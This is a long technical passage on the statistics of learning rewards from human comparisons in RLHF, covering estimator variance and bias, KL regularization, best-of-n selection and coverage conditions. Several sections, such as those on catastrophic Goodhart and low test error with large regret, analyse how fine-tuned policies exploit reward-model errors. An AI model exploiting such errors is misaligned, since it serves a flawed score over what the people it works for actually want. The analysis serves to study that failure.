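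Drawing the pairs from π* is an idealization. Pairs drawn from the reference policy may rarely differ in features that matter under π*, in which case the trace exceeds 2d, sometimes by a large factor.

### Variance that does not affect the policy

The total sampling variance of the weights (the sum of the diagonal entries of Cov(θ̂)) is a poor guide to policy quality. Suppose a reward has two features, one for whether an answer includes an example and one for whether it is in verse. Under π*, half of the answers include an example and 1% are in verse, independently of each other, so the feature variances are 0.25 and about 0.01.

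| Estimator | Sampling variance, weight on examples | Sampling variance, weight on verse | Total | Expected gap at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.023 |

Both estimators have the same total variance, but B's expected gap is nearly seven times as large because B is imprecise about a choice the policy makes in every answer, while A is imprecise about one that rarely arises.

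The total also depends on the arbitrary choice of units. If developers measure length in hundreds of words instead of single words, the weight on length becomes 100 times larger and its variance 10,000 times larger. The policy and the expected gap stay the same, because the change in Σ_{π*} offsets the change in variance.

In the extreme case, a feature such as prompt length has the same value for every response to a prompt. Its weight shifts the reward of all those responses by the same amount, which affects neither the labels nor the policy. The matrix I is then not invertible, but one can drop the feature and apply the formula to the rest. Zhu and colleagues handle the same ambiguity by subtracting the same reference vector from every feature vector. Without this step, their bound can be arbitrarily large even when there are only two responses and the data determine their reward difference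 well.

Errors in the reward estimate are harmful when a direction varies under π* but hardly at all in the labelled pairs, because I⁻¹ is then large in a direction where Σ_{π*} gives errors a large weight.

### The bias of maximum likelihood

The covariance accounts for nearly all of the expected gap only if the bias is small. To leading order, θ̂ − θ* is I⁻¹ times an average of prediction errors, which has mean zero. The bias comes from the next term in the expansion, which exists because the logistic function is curved. That term contains products of two estimation errors, each of order 1/√n, so it is of order 1/n, and it does not average to zero. Solving for its mean gives

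bias ≈ −(1/2n)·I⁻¹·E[σ″(θ*ᵀz)·(zᵀI⁻¹z)·z],

where σ″ is the derivative of σ′. For one pair this reduces to (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the better response wins. This is the source of the bias of about 0.01 in the earlier example with 100 labels. Zhu and colleagues call their estimators unbiased, which is accurate only in the limit of many comparisons.

When reward differences are small and all pairs carry similar amounts of information, the bias is approximately (d/n)·θ*, so maximum likelihood exaggerates every reward difference by a proportion of about d/n. With 10 features and 10,000 comparisons, this is 0.1%. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 under π*, the resulting loss at β = 0.1 is (0.001 × 0.3)²/0.2, which is less than one part in 20,000 of the 0.01 loss due to sampling variance.

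The argument requires a correct model and far more comparisons than features. If there are at least as many features as comparisons, and no feature difference is a linear combination of the others, some weights predict every label correctly. Doubling those weights always increases the likelihood, so it has no maximum. The same can happen by chance in a small dataset, for example when all the annotators agree about a pair. The fitted weights then depend on whatever limits their size, such as a penalty or stopping training early, and the expansion doesn't guarantee that the resulting bias is small.

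### Guarantees for a finite number of comparisons

The covariance I⁻¹/n is exact only in the limit. For any n, Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a linear reward whose feature vectors have length at most L and whose weight vector has length at most B. When the data determine every weight, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_D ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

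The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward difference over the labelled pairs. C is an unspecified constant, and γ is σ′ evaluated at LB.

The bound falls with n at the right rate but can be far too large. When the labelled pairs are near-ties, the covariance formula gives a mean squared error of 4d/n on those pairs. The squared bound instead contains d/(γ²n), where 1/γ² is about 490 at LB = 3. The bound uses the value of γ for a nearly certain outcome on every comparison, even if most pairs are close.

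Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards also has a term that does not shrink as n grows. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this term. When the reward is nonlinear, the second derivative of the loss includes the label noise multiplied by the reward's curvature. Zhu and colleagues replaced this product with its largest possible value. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the noise has mean zero, so its average over many comparisons tends to zero.

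Their theorem assumes that the reward is smooth in its parameters, that the allowed parameters lie within a limited radius, and that the true reward belongs to the chosen class. It also requires n to exceed an unspecified threshold. The average of ggᵀ, where g is the difference between the reward's gradients at the two responses in a labelled pair, must have a smallest eigenvalue α above zero. This means that the labelled pairs provide some information about every combination of parameters.

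Their bound for linear rewards contains no unknown constant, so one can evaluate it. The figures here assume that rewards for the same prompt differ by at most 1, and the bounds hold with 95% confidence. With 10 features and 10,000 comparisons, the error on the labelled pairs is at most 0.28, while the covariance formula gives a typical error of 0.063 for near-ties. With 4,096 features and 170,000 comparisons, the bound rises to 0.81 and the typical error to 0.31. A reward model that scored every response as zero would have an error of at most 1, so a bound of 0.81 is almost useless.

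Chen and colleagues also bound the gap in plain reward by 2b₁/√α times the parameter error, where b₁ is the largest gradient of the reward. Dividing by √α allows for the worst case, where all the error lies in the direction that the data cover least. With independently drawn pairs and a vector of 10 features whose length is at most 1, α cannot exceed 0.2. Even at α = 0.2, the bound is 1.24, which is more than any policy could lose when rewards differ by at most 1. Such bounds show that the error vanishes with enough data and what it depends on, but they are unsuitable for predicting how much a particular policy will lose.

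### Large neural networks

The parameter bounds fail when developers train the whole reward network. Each comparison contributes one direction to the matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is α, so a dataset of 170,000 comparisons covers at most 170,000 of the 7 billion directions in a network with 7 billion parameters. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore exactly zero, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound then places no limit on the error. Their experiment used a reward with 84 parameters for a simulated running robot.

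More data would not fully solve the problem, because exchanging two hidden units in the same layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the rewards. Many parameter values therefore represent the true reward equally well, and the distance from θ̂ to a single true parameter has no clear meaning. The covariance result in *PILAF* assumes that the estimate converges to one parameter value and that the information matrix is invertible, so it does not cover such networks.

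The policy depends only on differences in reward, so this ambiguity does not affect it. The conversion formula needs only the sampling covariance of the rewards themselves. The expected gap depends on how many independent ways the fitted rewards can vary between datasets, weighted by their effect on the policy. For a network trained end to end, no simple count of parameters gives that number. Substituting a parameter count of 7 billion for d in d/(βn), with 170,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, would give an absurd expected gap of about 400,000.

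*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a normal limiting distribution for the learned reward and uses it to construct confidence intervals. It estimates the reward and the differences between annotators from the same labels, which adds a term to the variance. For example, a 90% preference for one response could come from a moderate reward difference and reliable annotators, or from a larger difference and less reliable annotators.

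In their 2026 survey, Liu, Shi and Sun describe the general problem as largely open. Methods would have to remain valid when developers choose comparisons based on earlier results, when prompts are very unevenly distributed and when annotators disagree. The covariance I⁻¹/n is therefore easiest to justify when only a new final layer is trained on top of a fixed network. Liu, Shi and Sun limit the most direct application of their theory to this case in their paper on active learning.

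## Weak regularization and choosing the best-scoring response

The expected gap of d/(βn) holds only while the reward error stays well below β. Developers who want higher scores lower β, and a system that samples several responses and returns the highest-scoring one has no penalty weight. The error can then exceed β, and the loss is no longer proportional to the square of the error.

### A bound for errors of any size

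Let Ĵ(π) be the regularized value of a policy computed with r̂ instead of r*. The KL penalty is the same in both, so J(π) = Ĵ(π) − E_π[r̂ − r*]. Writing this for π* and for π̂ and subtracting gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_{π*}[r* − r̂] + E_{π̂}[r̂ − r*] − β·KL(π*‖π̂).

The last term is Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂). It cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy for r̂, so leaving it out gives an upper bound:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_{π*}[r* − r̂] + E_{π̂}[r̂ − r*].

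The bound is large when the estimated reward is too low on the optimal policy's responses or too high on the learned policy's responses. It never exceeds R, the difference between the largest and smallest error on a prompt. If the estimate is within 0.1 of the true reward on every response, the bound is therefore at most 0.2, however small β is.

The loss is also at most R²/(8β), by the same inequality that bounded the reference policy's shortfall. When R = 0.2 and β = 0.5, this bound is 0.01, which is much tighter than the bound R = 0.2. When β = 0.01, it is 0.5, so R is the tighter bound. The loss is therefore at most the smaller of R and R²/(8β), and the results below have the same form.

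*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reviews how earlier analyses arrived at the linear rate. When errors are small, leaving out the KL term gives a bound only about twice the true loss. The rate worsens at the next step, where those analyses replace both expectations with the average absolute error on the reference policy's responses, multiplied by a coverage factor. That average shrinks like 1/√n, so the bound on the gap does too.

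### The slow and fast regimes

For the multi-step problems with N simulator draws per combination of situation and action, Liu also proves how the gap behaves when the error is large. Let H be the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that still matter after discounting. Once N exceeds a multiple of H, Liu's Theorem 1 bounds the gap in regularized value, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, by a constant times

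min{√(H³/N), H³/(βN)}.

The error in the estimated Q-function is of order √(H³/N). Squaring that error and dividing by β gives H³/(βN). The two expressions are equal at N = H³/β², where the error and the gap are both about β. With H = 10 and constants ignored, this N is 4,000 draws for β = 0.5, 100,000 for β = 0.1 and 10 million for β = 0.01.

To halve a gap that is larger than β, the learner needs four times as many draws. Below β, twice as many are enough.

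In simulations with H = 40 and four values of β, the worst-case gap fell like 1/√N until the number of samples N reached about H³/β², and like 1/N beyond that. It stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the formula for N from 100 to 30 million. The constants in the proofs are much looser, so the theorem establishes the rates, but the evidence for the size of the gap comes only from the simulations.

### Why no method escapes the slow regime

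A better estimator cannot avoid the slow rate in the worst case. Suppose two responses to a prompt differ in true reward by 0.1, but nobody knows which is better. If 100 annotators voted, the better response would get 52.5 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the votes would barely help identify it.

Whatever the learner does, it ends up giving one of the responses some probability q. Let δ be the size of the difference, and assume that the reference policy gives each response half the time. If response 1 is better, the loss is β times the divergence of q from σ(δ/β). If response 2 is better, it is β times the divergence of q from σ(−δ/β). The sum of the two losses is convex and symmetric in q, so it is smallest at q = ½, where it equals

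2β·log cosh(δ/2β).

For small v, log cosh v is about v²/2, and for large v it is about v − log 2. The sum is therefore close to δ²/(4β) when δ is much smaller than β, and close to δ when δ is much larger than β. With δ = 0.1, the sum is 0.005 at β = 0.5 and 0.086 at β = 0.01. Under a strong penalty, splitting probability evenly between the responses loses little, because the optimal policy is also nearly even. Under a weak penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the better response, so an even split loses about half of δ whichever response is better.

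Liu uses this argument for Theorem 2. Two actions lead to loops that give a reward of 1 per step, and the loops differ slightly in their probability of continuing. A difference of order 1/√(HN) in that probability is too small to detect from N draws, but it changes the action's value by about H² times as much, or √(H³/N). Substituting this for δ gives both regimes of the upper bound from one formula. Any estimator loses at least three-eighths of the sum on at least one of the two problems. A second part of the theorem extends the result to many situations and to methods that choose each draw after seeing the previous ones.

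### Sharp results for a single decision

Writing a response and receiving one score for it is a single decision, so the one-step results are closer to preference fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers Bradley–Terry comparisons. For a gap of ε, any method needs at least on the order of

min{log M/(βε), log M/ε²}

comparisons on some problem, where M measures how many distinguishable reward functions the model can express. The bound applies for β below ¼ and ε below 1/256.

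Their matching method works in two stages. It first collects comparisons of responses from the reference policy until the reward error is below β everywhere, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/β². It then trains an intermediate policy, collects about 1/(βε) further comparisons of that policy's responses, and refits the reward on all the comparisons. The intermediate policy is close enough to π* that reward errors on its responses represent the errors that matter. The required numbers of comparisons also include a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward, because labels give little information about large reward differences.

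*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies noisy numerical scores instead of comparisons. There are S prompts with A possible responses each, and C is the largest factor by which π* raises any response's probability above its reference probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable worst-case gap is SAC/(βn) when n is above SAC/β², and √(SAC/n) when n is below it. With one prompt, 100 responses, C = 3 and β = 0.1, the formula changes at about 30,000 scores.

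The hardest problems differ between strong and weak penalties. Under a strong penalty, the optimal policy uses many responses, so the learner must score them all well, and small mistakes on different responses add up. Under a weak penalty, the difficult case in the proof has a third of the responses tied for best and the rest slightly worse. Earlier lower bounds used only two responses per prompt and missed a factor of √A in this regime.

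All three papers place the crossover where the typical error equals β, but their results differ in strength. Ji and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds over nearly the whole range of n and β, though for scores rather than human comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cover human comparisons, but their method matches the lower bound only when ε is small enough for the second stage to dominate. The crossover also agrees with the rule for linear rewards that n should be well above 2d/β².

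### Lowering β to approach the best plain reward

Choosing a tiny β, so that the penalty hardly matters, does not give both high plain reward and the fast 1/n rate.

If the reference policy chooses uniformly among A responses, the optimal policy π* may fall short of the best plain reward by up to β·log A. To bring this shortfall below ε, β must be about ε/log A, which is smaller than ε, so the problem is in the slow regime. The fast-rate formula does not reduce the number of samples needed, because 1/(βε) becomes log A/ε². With 100 responses and a target of 0.05, β must be about 0.011. Halving the target also halves the required β, so the number of samples rises fourfold. Liu makes the same point for problems with many decisions, where β must be smaller by another factor of H.

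The constant in a fast-rate bound may also grow as regularization weakens. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* proves a 1/ε rate without pessimism, but the bound includes a factor that equals e^(2/β) for a single decision. This factor is about 55 at β = 0.5 and almost 500 million at β = 0.1. The real loss may be far smaller than this upper bound, but at such values the guarantee is not useful in practice.

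The estimate β·log A overstates the loss when one response scores well above the others. With two responses whose rewards differ by δ and an even reference policy, π* loses δ·σ(−δ/β) of plain reward. This loss peaks at about 0.28β when δ is about 1.28β, and falls off exponentially for larger δ. The loss from a weak penalty and the loss from reward errors without any penalty both depend on how close the competing responses are in reward.

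### Choosing between two responses

With β = 0 the policy picks the response with the higher estimated reward. Let the true lead of the better response be δ, and let the estimated lead be normally distributed around δ with standard deviation s. The choice is wrong when the estimated lead is negative, which has probability Φ(−δ/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function. A wrong choice costs δ, so the expected loss in plain reward is

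δ·Φ(−δ/s).

| True lead δ | Chance of choosing the worse response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25s | 40% | 0.10s |
| 0.75s | 23% | 0.17s |
| 2s | 2.3% | 0.05s |
| 4s | 0.003% | 0.0001s |

When two responses are nearly tied in quality, mistakes are common but little quality is lost. Mistakes lose more quality when the better response has a large lead, but they are then very rare. The expected loss is greatest, at 0.17s, when the lead is about 0.75s.

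With 100 labels on a nearly tied pair, s is 0.2 and the expected loss is at most 0.034, which occurs at a true lead of 0.15. With 400 labels, s is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.017, at a true lead of 0.075. Because the worst-case lead shrinks in proportion to s, a bound that holds for all possible leads can only shrink like 1/√n. For a particular pair, the loss falls much faster. If the true lead is 0.5, going from 68 labels to 272 cuts the expected loss from about 0.01 to less than 0.0001.

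The loss over a set of prompts therefore depends on how many have leads comparable to s. A margin condition limits that number by assuming that the share of prompts with a lead above zero but below t is at most (t/δ₀)^α, for some constants δ₀ and α. A larger α means fewer near-ties. Averaging δ·Φ(−δ/s) over prompts then gives a loss of order s^(1+α), or n^(−(1+α)/2) when s shrinks like 1/√n.

If leads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, α is 1 and the average loss is s²/4, which is quadratic in the error even without a KL penalty. At s = 0.2, the average loss is 0.01, compared with the worst case of 0.034.

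Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) prove such rates in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* for policies learned from a fixed dataset of successive decisions. In one of their examples, the value of each action is linear in features of the situation, and α is 1. If the value of the best action always exceeds that of every worse action by at least some fixed amount, α is infinite and the loss falls to zero exponentially fast.

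A KL penalty gives the fast rate without the assumption that the best response leads the others by a fixed amount, but only for regularized value. A fixed lead is implausible for language models because a prompt has many responses that differ by a word or two and are almost equally good. Choosing the wrong one of these barely lowers quality. The large losses come from clearly worse responses whose scores are much too high, and a search over many candidates is likely to find some of them.

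### How selection turns noise into overestimation

Even if every estimate is correct on average, the estimate for the *chosen* option is too high on average, because positive errors make an option more likely to be chosen. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and studied it in decision analysis, where firms rank projects by estimated value. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard normal error. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

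The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, because the errors then rarely change which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the simulated figures for this case in a correction to their paper, but kept the conclusion. *The optimizer's curse (2026)*, a post on a statistics blog, credits them with the term and mentions a largely overlapping article that the blogger published a year after their paper.

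A chooser can overestimate the value of its choice without losing anything, as in the example with three worthless options, where no option was better. When two responses are tied and the choice is greedy, the estimated advantage over picking at random is too high by 0.40s on average, but the expected loss is zero.

Under a KL penalty the two are closely linked. The estimate overstates the learned policy's reward by E_{π̂}[r̂ − r*]. If the estimate is unbiased for every response, the average of E_{π*}[r̂ − r*] over datasets is zero, since π* does not depend on the data. The expected overstatement is therefore the average of the linear bound derived above, which equals

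β·KL(π̂‖π*) + β·KL(π*‖π̂).

The first of these terms is the gap, and the other is nearly equal to it when errors are small, so the estimate then overstates the learned policy's reward by about twice the expected gap. This result is derived here from the identities, not taken from a paper. In the earlier example with β = 0.5 and errors of ±0.2 in the reward difference, the expected gap was 0.0078 and the overstatement is 0.0157. Comparisons don't determine the reward's overall level, so in practice one has to measure the overstatement relative to a fixed policy, such as the reference policy.

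### The best of 16 responses

Many systems sample several responses from the reference policy and return the one the reward model scores highest, without updating the policy. Suppose the true rewards of the sampled responses and the errors in their scores are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.

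The true reward and the error have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The highest-scoring response has an average true reward of 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the reward model were perfect.

| Standard deviation of the error | Average winning score | Average true reward | Overstatement | Loss compared with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | 0 |
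| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.52 |

Halving the error from 1 to 0.5 cuts the loss by almost two-thirds. For smaller errors, the loss is close to quadratic in the error, and the overstatement is again about twice the loss.

Sampling more responses does not make the result worse in this model. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has an average score of 4.58 and an average true reward of 2.29, which is still half the score.

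Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards a prior expectation and move less reliable estimates further. In the example, this halves every score, which makes the forecast correct but leaves the same response highest-scoring. The adjustment can change which response scores highest only if it differs between responses, for instance by shrinking the scores of unusual responses more. Halving all rewards does change a KL-regularized policy, because it has the same effect as doubling β.

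### When the variance is no longer enough

The best-of-16 calculation assumes normally distributed errors. A few extreme errors can have the same variance and do far more damage. Suppose β = 0.5 and the errors of two reward estimates each have a variance of 0.01 across responses drawn from π*. The first estimate is 0.1 too high on responses that make up half of the probability and 0.1 too low on the rest. The second overrates a rare group of responses, with a total probability of one in 10,000, by 10 and is correct on all others.

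The first estimate lowers the regularized value by 0.0098, as the quadratic formula predicts. With the second estimate, the learned policy multiplies the odds of the rare responses by e^(10/0.5), or about 485 million, so it produces almost nothing else and the loss is 4.6. The exact formula for the loss averages the variance along the path from π* to π̂, and the variance at π* does not indicate how large the variance is further along.

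*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the limiting case, writing the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, the probability of exceeding x multiplied by e^(tx) goes to infinity as x grows. This means the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

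Their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For every target M and every ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. The construction raises the probability of exceeding some large t to c/t, which contributes at least c to the mean. If the original probability is 1/t² and c = 1, then at t = 1,000 the probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the divergence is about 0.006. At t = 1,000,000 the divergence is only about 0.00001, for the same contribution to the mean. If the original probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay close to 1 for all large t.

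Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high learned reward at an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy. If the true utility is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), a small divergence can change its average only slightly. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the learned reward can go to infinity while the true utility is no higher than the reference policy's, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The result does not require the error to be independent of the utility, and a finite variance does not prevent it.

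The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. Bounding the reward also rules out the infinite case, but the practical problem remains, since an overestimate of 10 was enough to ruin the policy in the example above.

### What light, independent tails change

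Kwa and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result, Theorem 4. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the expected utility of the optimal policy for U goes to infinity as β goes to zero. Reweighting by exp(U/β) multiplies a factor for the utility by a factor for the error, so the policy shifts each separately. In the normal case, if V has variance v² under the reference policy, its mean rises by v²/β, whatever the variance of X. The error inflates the score and adds to the KL penalty, but it doesn't stop the true utility from growing.

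The condition seems to need strengthening. An exponential distribution counts as light-tailed, but if X has one with mean 1, the average of exp(U/β) is infinite for every β up to 1, and the objective has no optimal policy. The theorem makes sense if that average is finite for all β, as it is for normal errors. (This objection follows from the formula for the optimal policy and does not appear in the paper.)

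Choosing responses with a score above a threshold t behaves similarly. Theorem 5 shows that, when utility and error are independent, the average utility of the selected responses returns to its level without selection as t rises, if the error's tail meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy and is sufficiently heavier than the utility's. Theorem 6 shows that the average utility grows without limit if the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, goes to zero as t rises. Exponential errors are an intermediate case. With a standard normal utility and an exponential error of mean 1, the average utility of the selected responses levels off at 1, so beyond some point stricter selection only picks out larger errors.

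Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores of the Llama texts looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but few policies start from random text.

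They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was not a way to reach a high score with little divergence. Nobody can observe the learned reward's error without knowing the true utility, so these tests examined only the reward itself. But if the reward is light-tailed, its error is unlikely to be heavy-tailed, because the true utility would have to cancel the error's extreme values.

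The assumption that errors are independent of utility is the less plausible one, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate it. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, and length beyond some point makes answers worse, then the highest scores go to responses with large errors and low utility. Stronger optimization will then lower the true reward even if the errors have light tails.

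## Errors on responses the data rarely contain

A reward model's test error usually measures its accuracy on the reference policy's responses, but the loss of value depends on its errors on the fine-tuned policy's responses. A response that the reference policy almost never gives can have a large error without raising the test error much. If the error is positive, fine-tuning makes that response more common.

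### The change-of-distribution bound

Let e(y,y′) be the error in the estimated reward difference between two responses, and let ε be the root-mean-square of e over pairs drawn independently from the reference policy. Now draw y from another policy π and keep y′ from the reference policy. Reweighting the responses gives

E[|e|], with y from π, = E[(π(y)/π_ref(y))·|e|], with y from π_ref.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Therefore

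E[|e|] ≤ √C_π·ε, where C_π = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The coverage coefficient C_π equals 1 when π is the reference policy and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference policy seldom gives. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use this bound for preference data in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They note that C_π is 1 plus twice the χ²-divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each response's probability.

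The bound can be nearly tight. Suppose r̂ is wrong by 0.22 on one response, which the reference policy gives one time in 1,000, and exact on all others. The root-mean-square error on labelled pairs is then 0.01. A policy that always gives this response has C_π = 1,000, so the bound on its average error is 0.31, while the actual error is 0.22.

### Coverage of all policies and of the optimal policy

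The gap in regularized value was at most E_{π*}[r* − r̂] + E_{π̂}[r̂ − r*]. Measuring both errors relative to the reference policy's average error leaves the sum unchanged, and the change-of-distribution bound then gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (√C_{π*} + √C_{π̂})·ε.

C_{π*} is a fixed property of the problem, but C_{π̂} depends on the learned policy and therefore on the errors in the reward. A guarantee made before collecting the data must then hold for every policy that training might return. This requires the data to cover all policies, a condition called all-policy concentrability, and the guarantee depends on the largest C_π in the policy class. A method that removes the term in π̂ requires the data to cover only the optimal policy, a condition called single-policy concentrability.

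The two coefficients can differ by orders of magnitude. In the earlier two-response example, where the reference policy is even and the optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time, C_{π*} is 1.21. If the prompt also has a third response that the reference policy gives one time in a million, and the policy class includes the policy that always gives it, the all-policy coefficient is at least a million. C_{π*} hardly changes unless that response is very good.

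If the labelled responses come from a policy other than π_ref, that policy replaces π_ref in the denominator. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* uses this definition. The coverage of π* also depends on β, because a weaker penalty moves π* further from π_ref.

### How little the KL penalty restricts the policy

The learned policy multiplies the reference probability of a response by exp(r̂(x,y)/β)/Z(x). If the estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z(x) is at least 1, so the factor is at most e^(1/β). This limit is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

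The factor comes close to the limit only when nearly all other responses score zero. In that case, a response with an estimated reward of 1 that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 times would make up half of the learned policy's output. If the other responses score 0.5 instead, the factor is about 148.

The penalty is weak because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the bound on the reward error grows with the square root of that ratio. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in 10,000 has a KL divergence of 9.2, so its penalty is 0.92 at β = 0.1. Its √C_π is 100, so even an ε of 0.01 allows a reward error of 1 on that response, which is larger than the penalty.

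### Low test error and large regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) proves a positive and a negative result about this problem. Regret is another name for the suboptimality gap.

| | What the theorem fixes first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | The data distribution | A sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret |
| Negative result | The expected test error | Some realistic data distributions allow that test error together with large regret |

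The results are compatible because how low the test error must be depends on the data distribution. By the change-of-distribution argument, the root-mean-square error on labelled pairs must be below about 0.0045 to keep the error below 0.1 on a response with a reference probability of one in 1,000. It must be below 0.00014 if the reference probability is one in a million. No single threshold works for every distribution, so a developer can't tell from test error alone whether a reward model is safe.

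The paper also shows that similar problems persist under the kinds of policy regularization used in RLHF. For example, suppose the KL penalty has weight β = 0.05 and nearly all responses have a true reward of 0.5, which r̂ estimates correctly. One response, with a reference probability of one in 22,000, has a true reward of 0 and an estimated reward of 1. The root-mean-square error on labelled pairs is below 0.01, but the learned policy gives the bad response half of the time, and its plain reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

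### An example in which maximum likelihood keeps failing

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy based on maximum likelihood does not improve with more comparisons, although the data cover the best response well. It has one prompt and four responses, and the reward is linear in the features below. (A third feature is zero for every response and has no effect.)

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
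|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The true weights are −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second. Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and these comparisons provide information only about the second weight. The remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the first weight.

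Response 3 is better than response 2 by 1, so the single annotator wrongly prefers response 2 in 27% of cases. When that happens, the likelihood increases with the first weight, and the estimate grows until it reaches the cap on the length of the weight vector, at about 1.4. Responses 1 and 2 then have higher estimated rewards than responses 3 and 4. A greedy policy picks response 1 or 2, whose true reward is at least 1 lower than that of response 4.

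Theorem 3.9 states that the expected gap in plain reward is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The written proof relies on n being above 500 to locate the second weight, but the conclusion hardly depends on that step. Whenever the first estimated weight is positive, response 1 outscores response 4 and response 2 outscores response 3, whatever the second weight is. At small n the cap can force the first weight below zero, but only if nearly all the other labels favour response 1, which is rare. (This extension to small n is worked out here.)

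The second pair has only one label however large n is, so its share of the data falls as 1/n. If a fixed 1% of comparisons were of that pair, maximum likelihood would eventually learn the first weight. The total number of comparisons can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the policy, but the example doesn't show that maximum likelihood fails on a fixed mixture of pairs.

A KL penalty does not prevent a poor policy here. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a quarter of the time and β = 0.5. When the single label is wrong, the learned policy gives response 1 or 2 about 94% of the time, compared with 12% for π*, and loses about 0.89 in regularized value.

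### How pessimism removes the learned policy's term

Zhu and colleagues replace the estimated value of each policy with a lower confidence bound. For linear rewards,

Ĵ(π) = (E_π[φ] − v)ᵀθ̂ − f·‖D^(−1/2)(E_π[φ] − v)‖,

where D is the average of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, v is a fixed reference vector, and f is the radius of a confidence set for the weights, which shrinks as 1/√n. The second term is large for policies whose features point in directions that annotators rarely compared.

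In the four-response problem, let v be the feature vector of response 3. The penalty on response 4 is then close to f, which goes to zero as n grows. The penalty on response 2 is f√n, which stays constant because there is always only one relevant label. A valid 95% confidence set has to include the true first weight of −1 even in the 27% of datasets where the estimate is 1.4. The penalty on response 2 must therefore be at least 2.4, which exceeds its apparent lead of 1.4. The pessimistic policy picks response 3 while the second weight is uncertain, which loses only 0.1. It switches to response 4 when there are enough labels, which takes about 1,600 comparisons if the bound is two standard deviations wide.

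The general argument splits the gap into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The third is at most zero whenever Ĵ is a valid lower bound. This is the term in which overestimated responses would otherwise do their damage. Only the first bracket remains, and it involves only the optimal policy. (Subtracting v shifts the value of every policy equally, so it does not affect the argument.)

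The resulting bound on the plain gap is proportional to f·‖D^(−1/2)(E_{π*}[φ] − v)‖ and falls as 1/√n if the data cover π*. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. With more than six features and enough comparisons, every method has a gap of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage norm is at most Λ.

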